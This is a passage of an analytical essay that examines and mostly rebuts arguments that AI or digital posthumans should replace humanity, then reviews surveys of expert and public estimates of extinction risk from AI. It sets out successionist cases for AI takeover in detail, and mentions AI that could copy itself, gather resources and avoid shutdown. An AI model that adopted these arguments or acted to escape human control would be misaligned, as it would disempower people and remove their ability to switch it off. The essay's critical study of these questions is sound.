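It also requires everyone to make the same choice, and they won't. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres claims that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want digital posthumans to take over. This is an assertion, not a survey result, but even a small minority would matter. If 10 per cent declined to change, 830 million biological humans would remain, roughly the world's population in the mid-18th century. As in Dave's harmless scan, a new line would begin while the original still existed. If the unchanged humans then died out against their will, the thriving posthumans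 would not make up for that loss, just as the android's good health doesn't make Jake's tumour matter less.

Biological humans could, in theory, disappear without anyone forcing them. Suppose that half of each generation chose to merge, and the rest had just enough children to replace themselves. After 18 generations, or about 450 years, today's 8.3 billion biological humans would have fallen to fewer than 32,000. Torres cites estimates of between 150 and 40,000 for the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to last. But families tend to pass on their way of life. The Amish, who refuse much modern technology, double in number about every 20 years, and groups like them would probably keep the species going as long as they had land and safety. So if biological humans did disappear, some of the last ones had probably lost the chance to refuse merging.

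Unaltered humans could lose the right to decline merging without any violence. They could lose access to jobs and land, as in the earlier scenarios, and hospitals might stop treating unaltered bodies. A mother who uploads because she can't otherwise support her children has consented, but under pressure she could justly resent. A real right to decline would have to include enough land, income and medical care to raise children who could also decline. Posthumans would have to keep respecting that right for centuries after they became strong enough to ignore it.

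## Would it be bad if AI replaced humanity?

Posthumans who had once been people would at least remember human lives, but successionists are willing to leave the future to AI systems that were never human. In October 2025 the author David Price called some of them "cheerful apocalyptics" in the Wall Street Journal. According to Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Price had been used to optimists who thought alignment would be easy and pessimists who feared extermination, but this third group wanted to know what the big deal was. Its members make several separate arguments, and an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

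### The "Worthy Successor" symposium

In September 2025 the AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

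Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that people should merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution, though he expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they had learned from human writing, but by that reasoning it would also live on in a well-stocked library.

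Samuel thinks successionism is becoming highly influential. Her report shows that people close to the technology hold the view, though not everyone who attended agrees with it, as Carson's presence shows. She also mentions the investor Marc Andreessen, who named supporters of effective accelerationism among his "patron saints". The movement, known as e/acc, began online in 2022, and its supporters want AI to be developed as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Andreessen, however, has called the combination of technology and capitalism perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is", as quoted by the philosopher Vincent Lê in *The no-human future* (2026). Someone can want AI to arrive quickly because they expect it to serve people. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told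 Price that few people want humanity to get out of the way, but that those few hold very influential positions.

### AI as humanity's children

The oldest of the modern arguments treats AI as offspring. Moravec gave it a name in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he expected intelligent machines to work for people for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while humans, like aged parents, "silently fade away". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked in a 1994 article for Scientific American whether robots would inherit the Earth. He answered that they would, but that they would be our children. He added that people owed their minds to all the creatures that had lived and died in the course of evolution, and had a duty not to let that work go to waste. Their argument is roughly this:

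1. Intelligent machines will inherit human knowledge and culture, although they won't inherit human genes.
2. Knowledge and culture matter more than genes in making someone our descendant.
3. Good parents are glad when their children surpass them and eventually take their place.
4. People should therefore be glad for intelligent machines to take humanity's place.

The second premise is quite plausible, since adoptive parents don't love their children less for having different DNA. The third is the weak one. Children take their parents' place because the parents grow old and die of causes unrelated to the children, and the two generations usually share the world for decades first. Parents can be proud of a daughter's career without having to disappear so that she can pursue it. In Moravec's own forecast, the machines eventually price biological humans out of existence, which we would not normally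 consider a good outcome for parents if their child did it to them.

Humanity has no fixed lifespan. Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told Price that most species go extinct. That is true, but a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and ours is only about 300,000 years old.

Sutton also asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. They wouldn't, and if an AI could suffer and had interests of its own, its makers might owe it similar restraint. But parents spend many years teaching a child how to behave before it has much power, and if the child grows up to be violent, the police can step in. A superintelligence might become powerful within months of its creation, and perhaps nobody could stop it. Most people also have no part in building AI, so the comparison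 with parents doesn't apply to them.

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, gives a better reason to want such children. He argues that they could make people's own lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after we die. People do seem to care whether such lives continue. A cancer researcher, for example, would probably lose heart on learning that there would be no one left to treat in the next century. But artificial offspring could continue our projects alongside human grandchildren, so Danaher's argument for creating them gives no reason to remove anyone.

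### Succession as inevitable

Sutton gave a fuller argument in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level AI, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.
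5. Power will therefore pass to AI, or to people whom AI has augmented.

This is a respectable forecast, but it isn't certain. Countries protected the ozone layer without a common government. The fourth premise isn't generally true of humans, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. It would be more convincing if applied to a machine that was better than everyone at politics and strategy as well as mathematics. The conclusion also includes augmented people, so Sutton's forecast could come true through merging.

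None of the five steps is about whether succession would be good. Sutton (2026) addressed that question in *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles. He described AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, and concluded that people should meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". That conclusion follows only if people should welcome whatever is bound to happen next, and this premise is false. The Sun will make the Earth too hot to live on in about a billion years, but people don't have to take pride in that. Doctors are also right to postpone their patients' deaths, even though every patient will eventually die.

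Calling an AI takeover "inevitable" also doesn't help much in deciding what to do. If AI will take over whatever people think, their courage and pride make no difference to the outcome. It seems much more likely that people's attitudes affect how soon AI takes over, or which AI does. In that case those things are not inevitable, and people have to decide them on other grounds. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton himself expects superintelligent agents to take several decades, which leaves time for choices.

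Sutton also has other grounds. He has called the result an "unalloyed good", and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that he told Price there is nothing "sacred about human DNA". He said he thought it would be OK for people to disappear if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. This is conditional and milder than the headlines about it, but someone who accepts it still needs a reason to think that a universe without humans would be better.

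### Better lives than ours

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), offers one. His argument is the most careful of the group:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds with every morally important feature of human minds, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty.
2. They will find it comparatively easy to leave out human failings, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
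3. The resulting creatures could have much better lives than humans while using fewer resources.
4. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. People should therefore engineer humanity's extinction and devote the planet's resources to such creatures.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, humans would have fewer children or none, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He doesn't claim that people have a strict duty to do this, only that it would be the "good and decent" thing. He admits that he can't properly defend the first premise, and says that readers who find the conclusion absurd may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

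The fourth premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is about making the future better even when doing so changes who will exist. Almost any large decision affects who meets whom and when they have children, so it changes which people are born. Someone born into a hotter world in 2150 might never have existed if their great-grandparents had stopped burning coal, so they can't complain that the coal made them worse off. Most people still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. If they are right, the quality of future lives matters even when our choices determine whose lives they are. Shiller then argues that nobody can draw a clear line between refusing to make the future worse and choosing to make it better. Most big policies have both good and bad effects, and unless the good effects count for something, almost every such policy would be forbidden.

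Shiller sees the choice as one between two possible future populations, neither of which has a prior claim to exist. This weakens a common objection to replacing humanity with AI, which is that nobody has a duty to create happy beings because beings who never exist can't miss anything. The same reasoning applies to the humans of 2150, who don't exist yet either.

He also considers whether people could improve themselves instead. He thinks it would be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that did not evolve to be easy to fix, and that improved humans would still need a lot of farmland. To the objection that struggle makes life worthwhile, he replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already. These answers are reasonable if his first two premises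 are true, but they assume designers with almost unlimited skill.

Shiller's conclusion goes further than his premises require. Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion humans with lives worth 60 points each or 50 billion artificial creatures with lives worth 95 points each. The total would be 600 billion points for humans alone and 4,750 billion for the artificial creatures alone. If humans kept 1 per cent of the resources, 100 million of them could live on, and the total would be about 4,709 billion, less than 1 per cent below the maximum. Resources beyond the Earth would make the loss even smaller. Shiller partly accepts this, since he would allow small communities of humans to remain for the sake of diversity.

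He could answer that the same 1 per cent would support 500 million excellent artificial lives, and his arithmetic would be right. But accepting the argument would mean giving up the whole human species for an improvement of less than 1 per cent, and only someone who thinks that nothing counts except total well-being has to accept it.

### A worthy successor

Faggella puts the emphasis on worth. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series about the posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". At the symposium he compared consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame, and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it. His argument has three steps:

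1. What ultimately matters is the flame, and the torch matters because it carries the flame.
2. AI might carry the flame much further than humans can, and have experiences and kinds of moral value that humans can't imagine.
3. If so, people should let AI take over from them.

The torch image works against Faggella's conclusion, because a torch can light another and keep burning. Faggella needs to show that humans would get in the way, for instance by misgoverning beings much better than themselves. That could happen, and human rule might be a moral disaster if people created billions of conscious AI systems and treated them as property. But freeing those systems, or sharing power with them, would deal with the problem without ending human life.

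Humans would also have to decide which AI is worthy of replacing them. This is hard to judge, because an AI that disagrees with us about morality may have noticed something we missed or may have bad values, and agreement is no evidence that it can see further than we can. People have sometimes learned from moral reformers they first thought mad, so the difficulty isn't hopeless. But they could argue with those reformers for decades and change their minds again, whereas we could not undo a handover to a much more powerful mind if we chose wrongly.

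### Land's rejection of human-centred value

Moravec, Shiller and Faggella all want successors that would preserve something people value, but the English philosopher Nick Land doesn't. In 1994 he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", as d'Ancona recalls in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

Lê thinks the common theme of Land's work is a lifelong attack on human narcissism. Everyone dies, and none of our beliefs or ideals will last, yet people still think as if the universe revolved around them. Around 1988 Land hoped that a revolution against capitalism would break this habit. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism was more destructive than any revolutionary, because it was on its way to producing a superintelligence. Some neo-Nazi terrorists now call themselves accelerationists too, but Lê points out that Land has no interest in preserving any human population.

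The argument also depends on what Land thinks about intelligence and goals. Most people who worry about misaligned AI accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Land rejects it, in a post from which Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Put together, his reasoning goes something like this:

1. Human values are products of evolution, and nothing outside nature makes them correct.
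2. The only goals that belong to intelligence as such are those that help with almost anything, including survival, resources and above all greater intelligence.
3. A mind that pursues greater intelligence for its own sake will defeat one that serves human purposes.
4. So human values will disappear, and there is no higher standpoint from which to call this bad.

The third premise is doubtful. An AI whose goal was to protect people would also have reason to become more intelligent, and to keep its goal while doing so. Looking after humans might slow it down a little, but it could still stay ahead if its lead was large enough. The premise also depends on competition never ending, although a dominant power or an enforceable agreement might end it.

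A more basic problem with the conclusion is that if there is no standpoint from which to judge human extinction bad, there is none from which to judge it good. Yet Lê's essay, in a passage that Science and Culture Today reproduces, describes Land's future as joyous to him and valuable because it brings an absolute and inhuman knowledge of reality. Preferring knowledge to people is still a human preference. Anyone who says that evolution discredits our love of our children must accept that it discredits our love of truth too.

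The philosopher Reza Negarestani, who also criticises traditional humanism, objects in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) to positions that are made immune to reasons. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* calls accelerationism "far too optimistic" because it gives history a fixed goal that justifies everything leading up to it. This criticism also applies to Sutton. Landymore makes the related point that the whole group gives humanity a special cosmic role as a stepping stone, even while describing it as expendable.

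### What if nobody is there?

The arguments require very different things of a successor, and only some of them require it to have any experiences.

| Argument | What the successor must have | Could an AI with no experiences qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Human knowledge and culture | Yes, unless only a conscious being can be a child |
| Inevitability | Enough intelligence to gain power | Yes |
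| Better lives | Much greater well-being from the same resources | No |
| Worthy successor | More consciousness and moral value than humans | No |
| Land | An unlimited drive towards intelligence | Yes |

If AI successors had no experiences, they could fill a galaxy with observatories and factories, and none of it would matter to any of them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls such a world a Disneyland without children. This is probably the strongest objection to replacement, because it gives even people with no special loyalty to humans a reason to fear replacement. Consciousness alone wouldn't be enough to make replacement good, since conscious but miserable successors would be worse than none.

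Shiller argues that machines could be conscious. Artificial components are getting better at doing what neurons do, so engineers could eventually assemble creatures that act as we do. We attribute experiences to other animals because they behave like us and similar brain processes produce that behavior, and we should judge machines the same way.

Both halves of that test matter because today's chatbots learned to talk like people from an enormous quantity of human writing, much of it about feelings. They would write convincingly about grief whether or not they felt any. Their resemblance to people is therefore weak evidence that they feel anything, unless something similar to human thought produces it.

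Researchers also disagree about which processes make something conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of information when that information becomes available to many specialised parts of the mind at once. Software could in principle be organised that way. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far the physical parts of a system act on one another as a single whole. Conventional computer chips score very low on that measure, whatever program they run. Other researchers think consciousness requires a living body that has to keep itself alive. So people might know everything about how a superintelligence worked and still disagree about whether it felt anything. Asking it might not settle the disagreement, because it would have a stake in what people concluded.

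Successionists can reply, correctly, that nobody has proof of other people's consciousness either. But other people have brains like ours, with the same evolutionary history, which is very good evidence that they are conscious. We also don't usually risk everyone's existence on being right about it.

Their better reply is that the possible gain justifies some risk. In the earlier example, a world of happy machines was worth about eight times as much as a world of humans, so replacement would have the higher expected value if the machines had more than about a 13 per cent chance of being conscious. Most people would recoil from an 87 per cent chance of an empty world, and keeping some humans would have a higher expected value than replacing them all. If the chance of consciousness is 50 per cent, complete replacement is worth 2,375 billion points on average. If humans instead kept 1 per cent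 of the resources, and would take the planet back if they discovered that the machines were not conscious, the average would be about 2,654 billion.

But a reserve of humans could provide insurance only if they had kept the power to switch the machines off and the knowledge to run the world themselves.

### Consent and second thoughts

Almost nobody has agreed to be replaced. A company that deliberately built humanity's successor would be deciding the future of billions of people who had never heard of the plan. In his talk, Sutton called for decentralised cooperation instead of control based on fear. Replacing people without their consent fits badly with that, because people can cooperate only if they are able to refuse.

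Shiller takes consent seriously and wouldn't stop anyone from having natural children, which undermines most of his conclusion. Some people would certainly want them, so, as with voluntary merging, the likely result is a smaller human population living beside the machines. That is replacement if the machines run the world, but it isn't extinction. Even if the population halved with each generation, extinction would take centuries, and for most of that time people could change their minds.

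Successionists might say that no generation has ever consented to what followed. Medieval farmers didn't vote for factories, and many would have hated them. That's a fair point, but each of those generations left human descendants who could reject what they had inherited, and sometimes did. Successionists might also say that the beings who would benefit can't vote because they don't exist yet, but unborn humans can't vote either.

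Someone who favours replacement should still be very reluctant to do it early, because extinction can't be undone and better successors would be just as good after a long delay. Bostrom calculated the loss from delay in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, although he was writing about the colonisation of space. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would reduce its value by 1 per cent. By that standard, it would be worth waiting 10 million years to raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. Waiting a few centuries for research into consciousness would be worthwhile even if it raised that chance only slightly.

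A successionist could object that other developers won't wait, or that a society that keeps delaying may never go ahead. Permanent stagnation is a real risk, but it is a poor reason to hurry while nobody can tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one. The more serious concern is that a worse developer might build a successor first. That concern gives successionists and their opponents a shared interest in stopping the most reckless developers.

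### Is it prejudice to side with humans?

At Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk disagreed, and Page called him a "speciesist". Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because it belongs to another species, and the word was deliberately modelled on "racism". Shiller makes the same charge, listing attachment to our species alongside well-known biases in favour of our own sex or race. Faggella made a similar point to Price, saying that opposable thumbs would not be the eternal source of all moral value.

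The British philosopher Bernard Williams, who wasn't writing about AI, argued in his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006) that loyalty to human beings plays a different part in our thinking than racism does. Racists who have to defend themselves usually make some further claim, such as that the other group is less intelligent, and the claim is false. But people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason for helping someone, and nearly everyone understands it without any further claim about her abilities.

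Williams also denied that the universe has a point of view. If it doesn't, humans are neither important nor unimportant to it, and a person who favours humans isn't making a mistake about how important we are to the universe. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and well-informed aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. We might follow their reasoning and still resist them. He thought the appropriate question would be "Which side are you on?"

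Samuel makes a similar point when she writes that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good answer to Land and to anyone else who talks about what the universe wants. It is a weaker answer to Shiller, who never appeals to the universe, because each of his artificial creatures would also be someone, and their happy lives would be valuable to them.

The philosopher Peter Singer, who did most to popularise the idea of speciesism, replied that people ask "Which side are you on?" in wartime and ethnic conflict to silence anyone who doubts the cause. He is right that the question can't justify everything done in our name, but some loyalty can still be justified. A mother may spend her savings on her daughter rather than on another child's school fees, but she must not poison that child to get her daughter a place. Similarly, people could be entitled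 to keep living, have children and run their own affairs even if other beings would use the resources better, without being entitled to torture or enslave conscious machines.

Whether the charge of speciesism holds depends partly on whether conscious AI already exists. If none exists, declining to build humanity's replacement wrongs no AI. If people had already created billions of conscious systems, those systems would have moral claims, and "we are human" would be a bad reason to ignore them, though it is a reason to be careful about creating such beings in the first place.

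Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, defended partiality towards humans, which he calls "human chauvinism", in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026. He said that people built civilisation and that this justifies their continued control, even if AI systems "join that conversation". The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a report of the lecture, shares his conclusion but objects that he did not explain what makes human life good.

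Ball's appeal to history could also justify AI control. If humans deserve control because they built the world, then so would AI systems that do most of the building over the next century. Newborn babies haven't built anything, and nobody thinks they count for less. Williams's version is safer because it doesn't make people earn their place, but it leaves open who belongs to "us". Sutton suggested to Patel that people can choose whether to see AI as part of humanity. After a lifetime with artificial friends and colleagues, some people might sincerely do so, which would put them on the side of both humans and AI.

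### Disagreements about facts and about values

Suppose researchers proved that a certain AI was conscious, happy and wise, and that humanity could fade out without anyone suffering. This would establish the facts that Shiller's and Faggella's arguments rely on, but someone who agreed with Williams could accept the proof and still oppose replacement. Further experiments couldn't settle the remaining disagreement, which is about whether people may prefer their own kind and whether the well-being of possible creatures can outweigh that preference.

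If researchers proved that no computer could ever be conscious, Shiller's argument would fail, and Faggella would have to look for another kind of successor. Land would have no reason to change his mind, because what he admires is intelligence. The dispute with him is about values, except where it concerns his predictions about which minds would win.

Whether replacement is inevitable depends on what people choose to build, and they will choose partly according to whether they think replacement would be good, so the question is not purely factual. If enough people believe Sutton that replacement is inevitable, they may stop resisting and make his forecast come true.

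The harm to people alive is also partly an empirical question and partly a moral one. Psychologists could find out whether the last human generation would feel bereaved or contented among its artificial descendants, but not whether contentment would make humanity's end acceptable. Someone might be happy in a world without grandchildren because an AI had persuaded them not to want any.

Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionist views appeal partly because they make a frightening prospect easier to bear, but that doesn't make them false. Shiller similarly warns that people who reject his conclusion only because they doubt that machines can be conscious haven't answered the moral question, and that a better theory of consciousness might one day remove their objection.

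## How likely do experts and the public think these outcomes are?

About half of the AI researchers in the largest regular survey of the field think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026.

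AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 replies remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. In its general question on extinction, AI Impacts asked how probable it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Other groups have given very different answers to similar questions.

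| Group | Date | Outcome | Time limit | Sample | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | "Extremely bad" long-run effects of human-level AI, such as extinction | None | 352 (whole survey) | 5% | – |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Same as 2023 | None | 1,580 (whole survey) | 10% | 18.3% |
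| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 169 (whole tournament) | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | As above | 3% | – |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| American adults | October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | None | 1,770 | 53% of people called it likely | – |
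| Language models | November 2026 | Same as AI researchers, 2023 | None | 241 models | 10.0% | 10.2% |

The researchers' mean is much higher than their median because a minority give very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 per cent of the 2023 answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Adopting the view of a researcher picked at random would give, on average, the mean. The median is the middle researcher's view, and many colleagues on either side strongly disagree with it.

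### Are researchers becoming more worried?

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if many answers are exactly 5 or 10 per cent, a few people changing their minds can move the median from 5 to 10. If about half of the 2024 respondents saw the general question, as in 2023, the rise in the mean is about twice its standard error, which is borderline evidence of a real change. Researchers probably became more worried, but by less than the doubling suggests.

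They also came to expect powerful AI sooner. In 2016, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024, that date had moved to 2042.

All of these answers predate the AI agents' break-ins and the mathematical results of 2026. Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In December 2024, only 34 per cent had preferred slower progress over the next five years, and another 34 per cent had preferred faster progress. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the difference can't show how many people changed their minds, but it fits the alarm that researchers have expressed in public this year.

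### Do surveys like this exaggerate?

Critics of these surveys usually question who answers them. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, was sceptical of the 2023 round because only 15 per cent of the people invited took part. The commenter wrote that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks and may not have opened the survey. The response rate has since fallen to 10 per cent.

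In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey, Grace responds to the concern that the low response rate biased the results. Low response rates are normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. AI Impacts also paid respondents to give people without strong views a reason to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction.

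Respondents to Grace's survey who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is Grace's best evidence that a small group of worried enthusiasts did not produce the result. Only about a tenth of respondents said the topic was a particular interest of theirs.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI will be able to do. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful have more reason to answer a survey about its future, and also more reason to think it could be dangerous. Some known biases would instead lower the estimated risk. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher risks. Researchers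 at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies publish less than they used to.

In the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but 90 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't reply. If only 30 per cent of those who didn't reply would have put the risk that high, the figure for everyone contacted would be about 32 per cent (0.10 × 51 + 0.90 × 30). It would then be false that half of the field sees a risk of at least 10 per cent, but it would still be remarkable for nearly a third to see that much risk in a technology they are helping to develop.

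People can give a disaster a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else. The estimates above are therefore compatible with a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which, according to Portfolio, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write whatever they liked. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with the wrong goals. The distinction between concern and probability also applies to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in several rounds and sees the group's earlier answers before each new one. A risk can be a high priority because it is likely, because it would be terrible or because somebody could do something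 about it, so a ranking of priorities can't be turned into a probability.

### How much does the wording matter?

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One had no conditions, one asked about the next 100 years, and one asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10 per cent for the version about control and 5 per cent for the other two. Taken together, these answers are inconsistent, because AI can't be more likely to cause extinction through loss of control than to cause it in any way at all. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

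The researchers' dates are even less consistent. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every job. Yet in 2024 the researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task by 2042, but of machines being able to do every job only by 2098. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Since a change of wording can move the same people's forecasts by half a century, there is reason to be cautious about relying on the difference between a 5 and a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

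The format of the answer can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, and the median was 2 per cent. It asked others for odds, and gave them the odds of some rare events for comparison. Their median was about one in 30 million. The examples may have lowered those answers, and a percentage scale may raise answers because few people think of typing 0.00001. Neither figure is a reliable measure of what the public believes. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but nobody has shown that the format doesn't affect their answers too.

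Careless reporting can also change what a forecast means. The institute runs a panel of experts called LEAP, and asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario itself, and corrected it after a critic objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. Every member could be sure that progress would be slow and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to say it had been rapid.

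### Why are superforecasters so much less worried?

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events such as elections and wars, usually months ahead. In 2022 the institute put 89 of them in a tournament with 80 experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers, and paid them all to debate for several months. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI experts' was 3 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2 and 12 per cent.

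Some of the gap arises because people who think AI could end humanity are more likely to become experts on the subject than people who think the idea is silly. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major danger, and 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. But someone could have joined the movement because they found its arguments convincing, so the difference doesn't show that the experts are wrong.

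The superforecasters' record is less reassuring than it seems. In the same tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. One result proves little, but both groups had thought it unlikely, the superforecasters more so.

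For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and remained so after weeks of discussion. The two sides also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer. The best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

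The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Severe harm meant extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, which is broader than existential catastrophe and accounts for some of the agreement. Even so, many of the sceptics seem to doubt that the danger will arrive this century more than they doubt that it exists.

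The institute returned to the subject in late spring 2026. It asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Bloomberg considers the institute's forecasts the best available, and concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high. Such a catastrophe could kill more than 800 million people and still leave seven billion alive, so the forecast gives only an upper limit on the chance of extinction.

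The AI safety leaders in the table have the opposite selection problem to the superforecasters. They were attending the invitation-only 2026 Summit on Existential Security, and even the least worried of them gave 5 per cent. Kulveit objected that the organisers had partly selected people who shared their outlook and then given them influential memos to read. An organiser replied that many of the attendees would have formed their views long before. Both points seem right, and they suggest that the median of 25 per cent reflects the views of a particular community rather than experts in general.

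### What do individual researchers think?

Several well-known researchers gave estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 per cent over the same period "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said nobody knew how to estimate the chance.

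Others gave higher estimates or no number. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent, with no time limit. Klainerman notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments don't regulate AI and developers don't agree to slow down. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no figure but spoke of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control in the very near future, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

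These estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and assume different conditions. If Hubinger's 10 per cent per decade continued until 2100, the total would be about 54 per cent (1 − 0.9<sup>7.4</sup>). He may well not expect the rate to stay constant, because someone who thinks the danger lies in building the first superintelligence would expect the risk to fall once people had survived it. Williams's figure is equivalent to about 33 per cent a year, but it applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35 per cent.

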